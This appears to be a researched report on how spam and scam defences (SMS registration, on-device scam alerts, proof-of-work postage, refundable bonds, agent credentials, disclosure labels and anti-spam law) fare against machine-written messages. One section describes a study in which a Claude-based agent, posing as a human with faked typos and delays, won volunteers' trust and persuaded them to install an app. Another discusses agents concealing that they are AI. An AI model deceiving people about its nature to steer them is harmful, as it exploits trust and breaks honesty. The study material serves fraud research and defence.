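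A business can send texts that show a name such as "MyBank" instead of a number, but SMS doesn't check that the name belongs to the sender. Phones commonly group texts by name, so a forged text can appear directly below the bank's real ones. Sender registration addresses this problem roughly as DMARC does for email. A business proves its identity and registers the names or numbers it will use, and carriers block or label texts from anyone who hasn't registered. Singapore has required registration of sender names since 2023, and texts from unregistered names arrive under the label "Likely-SCAM".

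A fraudster can avoid the register by texting from ordinary SIM cards, but the texts then show an unfamiliar number. A portable transmitter known as an SMS blaster avoids both the register and the carrier's filter, because its texts never enter the carrier's network. It imitates a phone mast, and nearby phones connect to it because its signal is strong. It then moves them to the old 2G standard, which doesn't require a network to prove its identity, and sends them texts under any name. However, it reaches only phones in the area, and many phones let their owners switch 2G off.

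Messaging apps also send texts over the internet, using RCS, the successor to SMS, or Apple's iMessage. These texts don't go through the carrier's SMS filter either. Google has barred more than 100 million suspicious numbers from sending RCS messages, according to Briefly's *Google's Built-In AI Defenses on Android Now Block 10 Billion Scam Messages*.

#### Machine-written texts

There is little published research on whether machine-written fraud texts get past SMS filters. Only three of the 56 core papers in the survey by Chen and colleagues focus on SMS, and the survey classes none of them as work on defences. The review *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) leaves a deeper analysis of how fraudsters could abuse language models to future work.

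The results of the email tests may not apply to text messages. A fraudulent text may be one sentence and a link, so rewriting the sentence leaves the link, a large part of the evidence, unchanged. Rewriting should help the sender more when the text has no link, as in a "wrong number" message meant only to get a reply. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some criminal groups have begun using language models to vary these greetings. Like individually worded emails, the varied greetings would be harder to fingerprint.

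### What an encrypted chat app can see

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone encrypts a message and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it. WhatsApp therefore can't run a text filter on its servers. It has to rely on account behavior, user reports and checks that run on the phone.

An account that messages hundreds of strangers looks suspicious whatever it writes. In March, Meta (2026), which owns WhatsApp, announced a warning based on other behaviour. Fraudsters sometimes trick WhatsApp users into linking their accounts to the fraudster's device, and the app now warns users when such a request looks suspicious. Facebook is testing a similar alert for friend requests from accounts that have few mutual friends or list a different country in their profile.

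WhatsApp removed 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WhatsApp takes down 6.8 million accounts linked to criminal scam centers* (2025). Meta removed another 10.9 million from Facebook and Instagram in all of 2025. These totals don't show what share of the fraudsters' accounts survived. Verifying replacements for all 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts at $1.02 each would cost about $7 million. That is little for an industry that laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency in four years, according to an estimate Gressel and colleagues cite.

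### Checks that run on the phone

The recipient's phone has to decrypt a message to display it, so software on the phone can check the text without sending it to the operator. Google, Apple and WhatsApp all offered checks of this kind in 2026.

| Feature | What it examines | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Google Messages, Scam Detection | Texts from unknown senders, including patterns across a conversation | More than 20 countries; the most advanced version only on some new phones in the US, Canada and Britain |
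| Apple Messages, spam filter | Incoming texts; it moves spam to a separate folder and disables the links | Since iOS 26 |
| Apple Trust Insights | How the user is behaving during a risky action such as a payment, never the content of messages | iOS 27, in apps that request it |
| WhatsApp, Scam Alert | Wording and conversation structure in messages from people who aren't contacts | Optional; limited test version in August |

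Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* reports that Android protects users from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That total includes everything Android blocked or warned about, but Google doesn't say what share of scams it missed or how often it raised false alarms. The other companies don't appear to have published accuracy figures either.

Apple also lets users put all messages from unknown senders in a separate folder (Apple, 2025). The sorting doesn't depend on wording, but it puts messages from a new client or a delivery driver in the same folder as messages from a fraudster.

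According to Meta (2026), Scam Alert has the phone download a model trained on scams that users have reported. If the model finds a likely scam, the recipient sees a warning that the sender can't see. The recipient can then block the sender, report the chat or mark it as trusted. WhatsApp learns only roughly how many warnings appeared and how people responded, from totals across many users.

Meta publishes the model's weights so that outsiders can confirm that it looks only for scams. This openness is valuable in a private chat app, but it also lets a fraudster run the model on their own computer and reword a message until no warning appears, as spammers can with SpamAssassin.

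The "trusted" button is another weak point, because Scam Alert never flags a chat again after the user presses it. A victim who believes the fraudster may well press it, perhaps at the fraudster's suggestion, and WhatsApp would then count a correct warning as a false alarm. Apple seems to have anticipated such pressure. In its *Meet Trust Insights* (2026), an engineer explains that a waiting period may apply when someone switches the feature off, because a fraudster may have told them to.

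Trust Insights uses timing, interaction patterns and basic sensor data to estimate whether somebody is coaching the user. It returns "medium", "high" or "unknown", and Apple warns developers not to treat "unknown" as low risk. In Apple's example, a user is about to send a large sum to a relative's supposed doctor. The result is "medium", so the payment app shows a warning and delays the transfer.

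Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model generated phone calls and about half of the targets disclosed sensitive information, including a third who did so despite a clear warning.

### Social networks and LinkedIn's button

An agent that emails strangers, like those on iLands, could send the same pitches from a social media account. A network of 1,140 accounts on X used generative AI to hold automated conversations, according to the Cambridge researchers. The link-sharing site Digg shut its app in March 2026 and blamed automated accounts, which had arrived within hours of its test launch.

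On 30 July 2026, LinkedIn added a menu option that lets users report a post because it "seems like AI slop", meaning low-quality AI-generated content. In *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company's product chief, Hari Srinivasan, said the reports would help LinkedIn tune its models. He also said that LinkedIn blocked hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day and had stopped billions of other automation attempts in about two months.

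More than a million people used the button in its first two weeks, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*. That is fewer than one in a thousand of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users, but their clicks still provide a lot of new training data. Srinivasan also reported that views of posts that LinkedIn classified as slop had fallen 40% from a few weeks earlier. LinkedIn's own classifier determines which posts count as slop, so these views would also fall if people learned to write slop that the classifier misses.

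Nobody outside LinkedIn can easily check how many of its posts are AI-generated. Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, flagged 40% of long posts and 30% of short ones as entirely AI-generated. *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* (Shibu, 2026) reports that LinkedIn disputes such estimates.

Readers who report a post as slop are judging its style. Their reports may help LinkedIn show fewer dull posts, but readers have no reason to report a well-written fraud as slop, and they may report an honest member who writes stiffly. The option also covers posts and comments, not direct messages, where a recruiter's pitch or an investment scam is more likely to begin. Limits on automation and stricter profile verification, which LinkedIn is also expanding, are more relevant to private messages.

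### Why friendly conversations get through

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends someone over weeks or months and then steers them towards a fake investment. Most of the messages are ordinary conversation. A filter that checks each message for a fraudulent request finds nothing until the end, when the victim already trusts the sender.

Gressel and colleagues tested this with conversations that a language model had written, 250 of each kind. The romance-baiting conversations covered seven days and stopped before any request for money. They ran three content-moderation tools on every message and counted a conversation as flagged by a tool if that tool flagged any message in it.

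| Conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's moderation tool | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

In the romance-baiting scams, the tools flagged only harmless messages, by mistake. OpenAI's tool, for instance, classified a joke about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. Only the Llama Guard column is of much use for judging fraud detection, because the other two tools look mainly for abusive language and missed the tax scams too. None of the three is the filter that a chat app or phone uses, so the test illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how well those filters work.

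A whole conversation can give a filter more evidence of a scam than a single message. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a scam, and each friendly message is 1.05 times as likely to occur in a scam as in a real friendship. One message leaves the odds at about 1 in 10,000. If 200 messages each added independent evidence, they would multiply the odds by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and the conversation would probably be a scam. Real messages are far from independent, so the gain would be much smaller, but a filter that keeps no record of earlier messages gets none of it.

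Fraudsters can also spread their persuasion across a conversation. Chen and colleagues scored phone scam scripts turn by turn. The score for appeals to reciprocity, such as offers of help, rose from 0.24 in the first turn to 0.61 in the sixth.

Google says its newest on-device model looks for these gradual patterns, and Scam Alert also considers the structure of a conversation. But both check only conversations with people the user doesn't already know. After a few weeks of daily chat, many victims will have saved the scammer as a contact, which could end the checks before money comes up. Scammers also move promising targets from dating sites and social networks to encrypted apps, so no single company sees the whole conversation.

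#### Language models as false friends

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could win people's trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, one a person and the other an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers believed both were people. The agent's software delayed its replies, split long messages and added small typos. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

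Ten volunteers (46%) followed the agent's app recommendation, and four (18%) followed the person's. The volunteers also reported trusting the agent more (p = 0.007). The compliance result is less certain because the difference was only six people and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners had only six hours of training, so they were probably less persuasive than experienced scammers. The volunteers were also told to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, while a real target can ignore a stranger from the start.

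Simulated scams between models succeed much less often. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) simulated 18,648 conversations in which one model tried to defraud another. The scam succeeded in 4.1% to 5.4% of them, and the model playing the victim detected it in about a third. The two results are compatible because installing a free app is a much smaller step than falling for a complete scam, and a model playing a victim may be more suspicious than a lonely person.

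Criminals already use these tools, though mostly with a person in control. All 34 scam-centre insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies. The researchers found no centre that had fully automated the weeks spent building a victim's trust. Insiders said the main obstacle to automation was cost, because trafficked workers' labour was still cheaper than a model.

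### Where wording matters least

Spam detection on encrypted chat apps depends least on wording, because operators can't read messages unless a user reports them. Fluent or varied text doesn't help a sender whose WhatsApp account is closed for contacting hundreds of strangers, except perhaps by reducing complaints. SMS registration doesn't depend on wording either, but carriers also filter the text of messages. SMS blasters avoid both checks. LinkedIn's slop reports depend most on wording.

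Detection based on account activity protects people mainly from mass messaging. A patient fraudster who writes to five people a day from one phone behaves much like an ordinary user, so an operator that sees only account activity has little to detect. The conversation may contain the best early evidence, but it is readable only on the two phones. Later, when the victim tries to send money, a payment app can delay the transfer without knowing what the fraudster wrote.

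## Charging, identifying and regulating senders

A charge, an identity check or a law can discourage someone from sending a message, whereas a filter acts on it after it has been sent. Heer, who complained in November 2026 about the pitches in his inbox, thinks email should have had a small digital postage fee from the start. Whether postage would help depends on how much each message earns the sender.

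### What a message earns

A bulk mailing is profitable only if the response rate times the value of a response exceeds the cost per message. In 2008, researchers measured the response to real spam by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers. They changed the links in some of its emails to lead to a harmless copy of the online pharmacy Storm was advertising. In 26 days, Storm addressed almost 348 million of these emails, which brought 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or about one attempted purchase per 12 million emails. The copied shop showed an error at checkout, so some buyers might not have completed a real order.

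The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, about 0.0008 cents per email. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email would have made the campaign lose money. Spammers for hire reportedly charged just under $80 per million emails, ten times what these emails earned, so the researchers suspected that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy for themselves.

A tailored email now costs about 3 cents to research and write, nearly 4,000 times what one of Storm's emails earned, so it makes money only if it gets a far better response. In the table, the response rates for the agent and the false invoice are invented, as is the invoice's value. The phishing row combines the click rate from Braunschweig with Heiding and colleagues' assumptions about the value of a click. The last column accounts for the 3-cent cost in every row except Storm's.

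| Sender | Response rate | Value of a response | Income per message | Charge that removes the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm's pharmacy spam | 1 in 12 million | $98 | 0.0008 cents | 0.0008 cents |
| Agent selling a $20 service | 1 in 100 | $20 | 20 cents | 17 cents |
| Tailored phishing | 1 in 410 | $136 | 33 cents | 30 cents |
| False invoice to a firm | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $50 | $49.97 |

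A charge per email high enough to stop bulk advertising would be too small for an ordinary user to notice. At 17 cents per email, someone who sends 40 emails a day would pay about $2,500 a year, but phishing and false invoices would still be profitable.

Storm's emails earned so little partly because filters kept most of them out of inboxes. If postage replaced filters and a thousand times as many emails reached readers, each email sent might earn 0.8 cents, and the charge would have to rise to match. Postage therefore makes more sense alongside filters than in place of them.

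### Paying with computing time

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that senders pay with computing time instead of money. One of them had returned from a short holiday to find 241 messages. Their system works like this:

1. The sender's mail program calculates a fingerprint of the message, the recipient's address and the time.
2. It solves a puzzle based on that fingerprint, which might take 10 seconds.
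3. The recipient's program checks the answer in about a hundredth of a second. It discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is too far from the present.

Solving a thousand puzzles must take about a thousand times as long as solving one. In the simplest version, the sender has to find a square root of a given number x modulo a large prime p. This is a number y whose square leaves the same remainder as x when divided by p. Finding y takes roughly a thousand multiplications if p has 1,024 binary digits, while checking it takes one.

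Friends could skip the puzzle by adding each other to a "frequent correspondent list". Some versions of the puzzle also have a secret shortcut for wanted bulk mail, such as a conference announcement. A central authority would hold the shortcut and charge senders a fee to use it.

*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a system that Back had proposed independently in 1997 and that needs no central authority. The sender's program takes a line containing the recipient's address and the date, adds a number, and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable string of binary digits. It tries new numbers until the string begins with k zeros. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, or about a million if k is 20, but the recipient can check the answer by running the function once. The recipient's program also records used answers so that nobody can reuse them.

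#### The cost to honest senders

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They put the cost of running a spammer's computer at $1 a day and assumed that advertisers might pay as much as 0.1 cents per email. The puzzle would then have to limit each computer to 2,000 emails a day, or one every 43 seconds.

But spammers also hijack other people's computers, which cost them almost nothing to run. If a million hijacked machines were solving puzzles, each email would need a puzzle that took 346 seconds to solve to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate mail. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so it would spend almost six hours a day solving puzzles.

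Many people send more email than the average. Laurie and Clayton examined the outgoing mail of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Their daily limits would have held back 0.6% to 1.6% of senders. Hourly limits would have affected 5% to 13%, because many people switched on their computers only shortly before writing.

Storm's results weaken the economic part of this argument. Laurie and Clayton took a response rate of 0.003% from newspaper reports, more than 350 times the rate the Storm researchers later measured. If an email earns 0.0008 cents, a computer that costs $1 a day has to send about 127,000 emails a day to pay for itself, and a puzzle that takes 0.7 seconds per email would prevent that. Hijacked computers remain a problem. Storm consisted of them, and more than 75,000 connected to the researchers' small part of the network. According to CircleID, Dwork herself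 later agreed that hijacked machines made the idea unusable.

Others tried to spare honest senders. In a 2004 message to a cryptography mailing list, Adam Back said he was using Hashcash to reduce false positives rather than requiring it from everyone. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed setting puzzles only for messages that a filter has already classified as spam. A machine-written email that gets past the filter would avoid the puzzle too. A third idea was to require proof of work only for a sender's first message to a recipient. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might change the calculation but warned of "lots of complications".

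Language models make computational postage even less useful. At Laurie and Clayton's costs, a 346-second puzzle adds about 0.4 cents to an email, which would hardly deter someone whose agent spends 3 cents on a message and earns 20. Wiping out that 17-cent profit would take about four hours of computing per email, a delay that is easier for an agent to tolerate than for a person emailing a doctor with a question.

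### Refundable bonds

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, replaced the fixed charge with a deposit. The recipient announces a price, and a stranger who wants to write has to put up that amount. After reading the message, the recipient either keeps the bond or returns it. The sender's expected cost is

cost of sending + chance of losing the bond × size of the bond

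With a 50-cent bond, the agent in the table would lose 33 cents on every email if recipients always kept the money. An old school friend who sent an email would get the 50 cents back.

Loder and colleagues show that bonds can do better than even a perfect filter. If a pitch is worth $1 to its sender but wastes 29 cents' worth of the recipient's time, a perfect filter blocks it. With a 50-cent bond, the recipient reads the pitch, keeps the bond and comes out 21 cents ahead. The sender gains 47 cents after paying the bond and 3 cents to write the pitch.

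Recipients have a reason to ask for too much, however. If the values of messages are evenly spread and recipients always keep the bond, the most profitable price for a recipient is

½ × (largest net gain to a sender − average net gain to the recipient)

If the largest gain is $1 and the average message leaves the recipient 29 cents worse off, this price comes to about 65 cents. The best price for senders and recipients together is 29 cents, which equals the harm an average message does. At 65 cents, some messages worth more than the harm they cause will never arrive.

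Bonds work badly against fraud because they depend on recipients knowing what a message was worth once they have read it. A clerk who believes a false invoice will probably return the bond. If one invoice in 1,000 succeeds, the fraudster loses about $500 in 50-cent bonds and gains $50,000.

#### Collecting the money

*Attention Bonds* (2008), a post by John Levine on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, objected that bonds would create new frauds. A fake bank could issue worthless bonds, or a fraudster could trick people into writing to an address that keeps their money. Levine, who later co-wrote the current DMARC standard, also pointed out that $2 would be a large part of a week's spare income for a student in Iraq, who might not have a bank account at all. He saw payment volume as another obstacle, estimating that bonds on one email in a hundred would require about a thousand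 times as many payments as the roughly 500,000 a day that PayPal then handled.

Payments between machines have become easier since then. The x402 protocol lets a website charge a visiting program, and *When Machines Pay Machines* reports more than 100 million payments since May 2025. That is still a small number for email. If a provider received 33 billion messages a day, the earlier estimate for one of Google's size, requiring bonds on 1% of them would produce more than 100 million payments in less than eight hours.

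A few people already invite agents to pay to send them messages. *talking to agents* uses x402 instead of credit cards, which are designed for people, so that an agent with a wallet can buy the right to send a message. Heed, a messaging protocol, sends the agent's fee to the recipient in cryptocurrency, though its developers warn that the contract handling the money is unaudited.

Paying may therefore be easier for software with a wallet than for Levine's student. A fee would still limit how much email an agent with little money could send. An iLands agent with tokens worth $10, for example, could pay a 25-cent fee at most 40 times. But the fee would not restrain a company's agent whose emails earn more than they cost to send.

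Selling access can also encourage advertising. In 2006, Yahoo and AOL planned to charge bulk senders a premium for direct access to inboxes. In BU Today's *how to kill spam dead in its tracks*, Van Alstyne predicted less deceptive mail but more advertising, since firms that could afford the fee would look legitimate. Recipients may also dislike being paid to receive email. Seth's Blog's *Revisiting stamps for email* (2023) notes that taking a stranger's money and then ignoring the message is awkward, and that one person's use of a paid inbox gives others little reason to adopt one.

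Cheap models and funded agents therefore change the case for charging senders money more than the case for making them solve puzzles. A refundable bond could deter low-value pitches, and agents can now pay it. But nobody appears to have tested one on a large mail system, and it would exclude some of the people recipients would most like to hear from.

### Approved senders and first contact

An approved-sender list lets mail from known addresses into the inbox and holds back the rest. In a challenge-response system, a stranger's first message triggers an automatic reply with a test, such as reading distorted letters. If the stranger passes, the system delivers the message and adds the address to the list. In first-contact screening, the recipient decides whether to accept each new sender. The email service HEY, for example, puts new senders in a separate queue until the user decides.

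Loder and colleagues note that accepting mail only from a list of approved senders forces strangers to ask for permission through another, often more expensive, channel. They also warn that forged addresses defeat such lists. Where domains enforce DMARC, it has reduced that problem. An automatic challenge, like a failure report, can go to an uninvolved person whose address was forged.

Tests stop some agents. The first agent that wrote to Schneier reported that tests had kept it out of Substack, four servers of the social network Mastodon and several other services. An agent that uses its owner's mailbox can get past a test by asking the owner to complete it.

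Screening saves the most work when the same senders write again. In the earlier example of 20,000 people with agents, senders almost never write to the same recipient twice, so almost every email would need a new decision. Making all ten of the day's decisions at once would disrupt the recipient less than finding the emails in the inbox, but the recipient would still have to make them.

### Tying an agent to a person

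Labeling an email as AI-written doesn't identify who is accountable for it. Kgomo proposes that when an agent contacts someone, its message should include proof of whose authority it is using, what that person has allowed, and how to reach someone who can stop it. He gives the example of an email to the philosopher Toby Ord from an agent that described itself as a journalist. The agent said that a human operator reviewed its publication decisions, but this doesn't mean that the operator had approved the email.

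A credential of this kind could build on existing signatures. The owner would prove their identity to an issuer, then sign a statement that names the agent, its purpose and an expiry date. The agent would attach the statement to each email, and the receiving server would check it. If one person ran a hundred agents from a hundred addresses, the server could add up the complaints about all of them. DKIM doesn't allow this because it identifies a domain, not a person.

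No such standard appears to be in use for email. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group, set up in 2025, is working on signatures for automated visitors to websites. A signature under its drafts would show which operator's key a program used, but not which person told the program to visit.

The table tests these measures against three difficult cases.

| Measure | A newcomer | Someone who needs anonymity | A thief with a stolen account |
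|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-sender list | Has to wait for approval | Can write from a new address but may never be read | Passes wherever the victim is on the list |
| Refundable bond | Has to find the money | May have to reveal a payment account | Pays nothing to the victim's regular contacts |
| Credential for agents | Can get one but has no record yet | Has to trust the issuer with a name | May be able to use the victim's credential until someone cancels it |
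| AI label | Faces no extra obstacle | Reveals no name | Leaves the label out |

The third column includes whistleblowers and people who write to a refuge about a violent partner. A mail provider could require credentials only from agents, but an agent could then avoid the requirement just by posing as a person.

The last column matters more for fraud. All four measures rely on something that belongs to the account, so whoever steals the account benefits from it too. The false invoice from Harbour Paper's real mailbox would pass all four.

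### Labels and the reward for hiding

Since 2004, email has had a header called "Auto-Submitted", which programs can use to mark messages that no person sent by hand, such as holiday replies. It doesn't show who wrote the text. A 2025 internet draft proposes an "AI-Disclosure" header with separate values for text that AI edited and text that it generated, but the draft is for web pages and is not a standard.

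AI senders also need a reason to label themselves. The agent that wrote to Schneier stated in the first line of everything it posted that it was an AI. It complained that there was "no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled", because websites refused it just as they refuse programs that hide what they are. It said that every incentive favours concealment.

The complaint makes economic sense, but the agent's experience supports it less strongly than it appears to. Most of the obstacles the agent listed were tests, or checks on the reputation of its internet address and the age of its accounts. Sites apply these before anyone reads a declaration, so they did not necessarily consider the label and reject it. A site may also have good reason to refuse honest bots, which still use its resources and its members' attention.

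Some sites do single out programs. The second agent examined Lemmy, a network of discussion sites, and found that 257 of the 477 that responded required an application to join. Eight of the application forms included an instruction for machines. On the largest site, a bot that follows the instruction identifies itself by answering "24+24". This catches programs that follow any instruction they read, but not those whose developers have instructed them to watch for such traps.

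One way to reward senders for labelling their mail would be to give that mail its own channel. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that some people want commercial spam, and propose an open channel, such as a separate folder, where no filter would block properly tagged advertising. A folder for mail from labelled agents could work the same way.

The folder's success would depend on how many people opened it. If 5% of recipients read it and half of unlabelled pitches reached an inbox, an agent that hid its nature would reach ten times as many people as one that labelled its email. Senders would label their email honestly only if filters became much better at catching concealed agents, or if concealment carried a penalty.

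### What the law requires

The main anti-spam laws in the United States, Canada and the European Union predate language models, but they apply to sales emails whether a person or a model wrote them.

| | US CAN-SPAM Act | Canada's anti-spam law | EU ePrivacy Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2004 | 1 July 2014 | Through national laws, due by 31 October 2003 |
| Consent before a first sales email | Not required | Required, but sometimes implied | Required for individuals; each country sets the rule for companies |
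| Sender's identity | Accurate headers and a postal address | Name and contact details | No disguised or concealed identity |
| Refusals | Sender must stop within 10 business days | Sender must stop within 10 business days | Sender must give a valid address for them |
| Duty to say that AI wrote it | None | None | None |

None of the three laws sets a minimum number of messages, so a single sales email can break the law even though it isn't spam by Spamhaus's definition. The American law also bans deceptive subject lines and requires the sender to identify an unsolicited advertisement as one. The pitches that annoyed Heer had no unsubscribe link, so they probably broke the law in all three places if they were commercial and offered no other clear way to refuse. The AI Village's thank-you notes advertised nothing, so these laws would not normally cover them.

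Canadian law implies consent if someone has published a business address without refusing unsolicited mail and the message is relevant to their work. The sender has to prove that this exception applies, even if an AI agent searched the web for addresses and tailored each pitch. In 2016, the Canadian regulator rejected this defence from Blackstone Learning, a training company that had emailed government employees, because finding an address online was not enough.

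EU law lets a firm email its existing customers about similar products if they can easily opt out. An AI agent that emails a sales pitch to any other private individual in the EU generally needs their consent first. It can't request that consent in an unsolicited email if the request is itself marketing.

#### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has a start date of 2 August 2026, adds duties about disclosure. They depend on how the sender uses the model:

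- If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. The exception is when this is already obvious. An agent that emails strangers and answers their replies fits this description fairly clearly.
- If a system generates text, its provider must mark the output in a machine-readable way. The duty doesn't cover tools that only help with standard editing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time for this duty.
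- If a person has a model draft an ordinary sales email and sends it by hand, Article 50 doesn't require that person to tell the recipient.

Much of the machine-written email people receive probably falls into the third case. The provider's watermark might identify it, but watermarks are unreliable in short or reworded emails. Labeling an email as machine-written also doesn't give the sender the consent that anti-spam law may require.

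### Who answers for an agent's choice

None of these laws recognises an agent as a person who can pay a fine, so responsibility falls on its owner, its developer or the platform. Similarly, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 for a wrong answer its website's chatbot gave about a refund, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible.

The CAN-SPAM Act applies to anyone who "initiates" a commercial email, which includes paying or persuading another person to send it. Someone who tells an AI agent to email 500 strangers to promote an app almost certainly initiates those emails. It is less clear whether the owner does if they only told the agent to earn money and it sends emails to do so. The agent is not "another person", so a regulator would have to argue that the owner used it as a tool to send the emails.

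A platform such as iLands might argue that it only carried the mail. The American law exempts automatic transmission, but only where someone else identified the recipients. If the platform's own software chose them, the exemption would be hard to claim. Canada's law is broader, since it also covers those who cause or permit a message to be sent. An owner who learns that an agent is emailing strangers and lets it continue would struggle to deny permitting it. Courts do not appear to have settled either question for agents.

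The way an agent finds addresses can make an unlawful mailing a more serious violation of the CAN-SPAM Act. This applies if the sender knew, or should have known, that software had collected the addresses from a website with a notice against passing them on. Levine's blog carries such a notice. An agent can read it, but the legal test is what the responsible person knew or should have known.

Regulators have mostly pursued identifiable companies. In August 2024, the security-camera firm Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million for more than 30 million marketing emails, which the US Federal Trade Commission called its largest penalty under the CAN-SPAM Act. The Canadian regulator reduced Blackstone's penalty for about 386,000 messages from C$640,000 to C$50,000. In September 2025, France's data protection authority fined Google €325 million, partly for showing advertisements among the emails in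 Gmail without consent. No regulator appears to have announced a penalty for email that an AI agent decided to send, or for a breach of Article 50.

In the break-even calculation, a fine counts as a cost equal to its size multiplied by the chance of paying it. Verkada's penalty comes to about 10 cents per email, and Blackstone's to about 13 Canadian cents. The agent that earns 20 cents from a 3-cent message would still make a profit even if it were certain to pay a 10-cent fine on each one. If regulators caught one such sender in a hundred, the expected cost would be a tenth of a cent per email. American law allows a much stronger deterrent, with a maximum penalty of more than $50,000 per email. But investigating 20,000 people who each send five emails a day would cost far more than investigating one company that sends them all.
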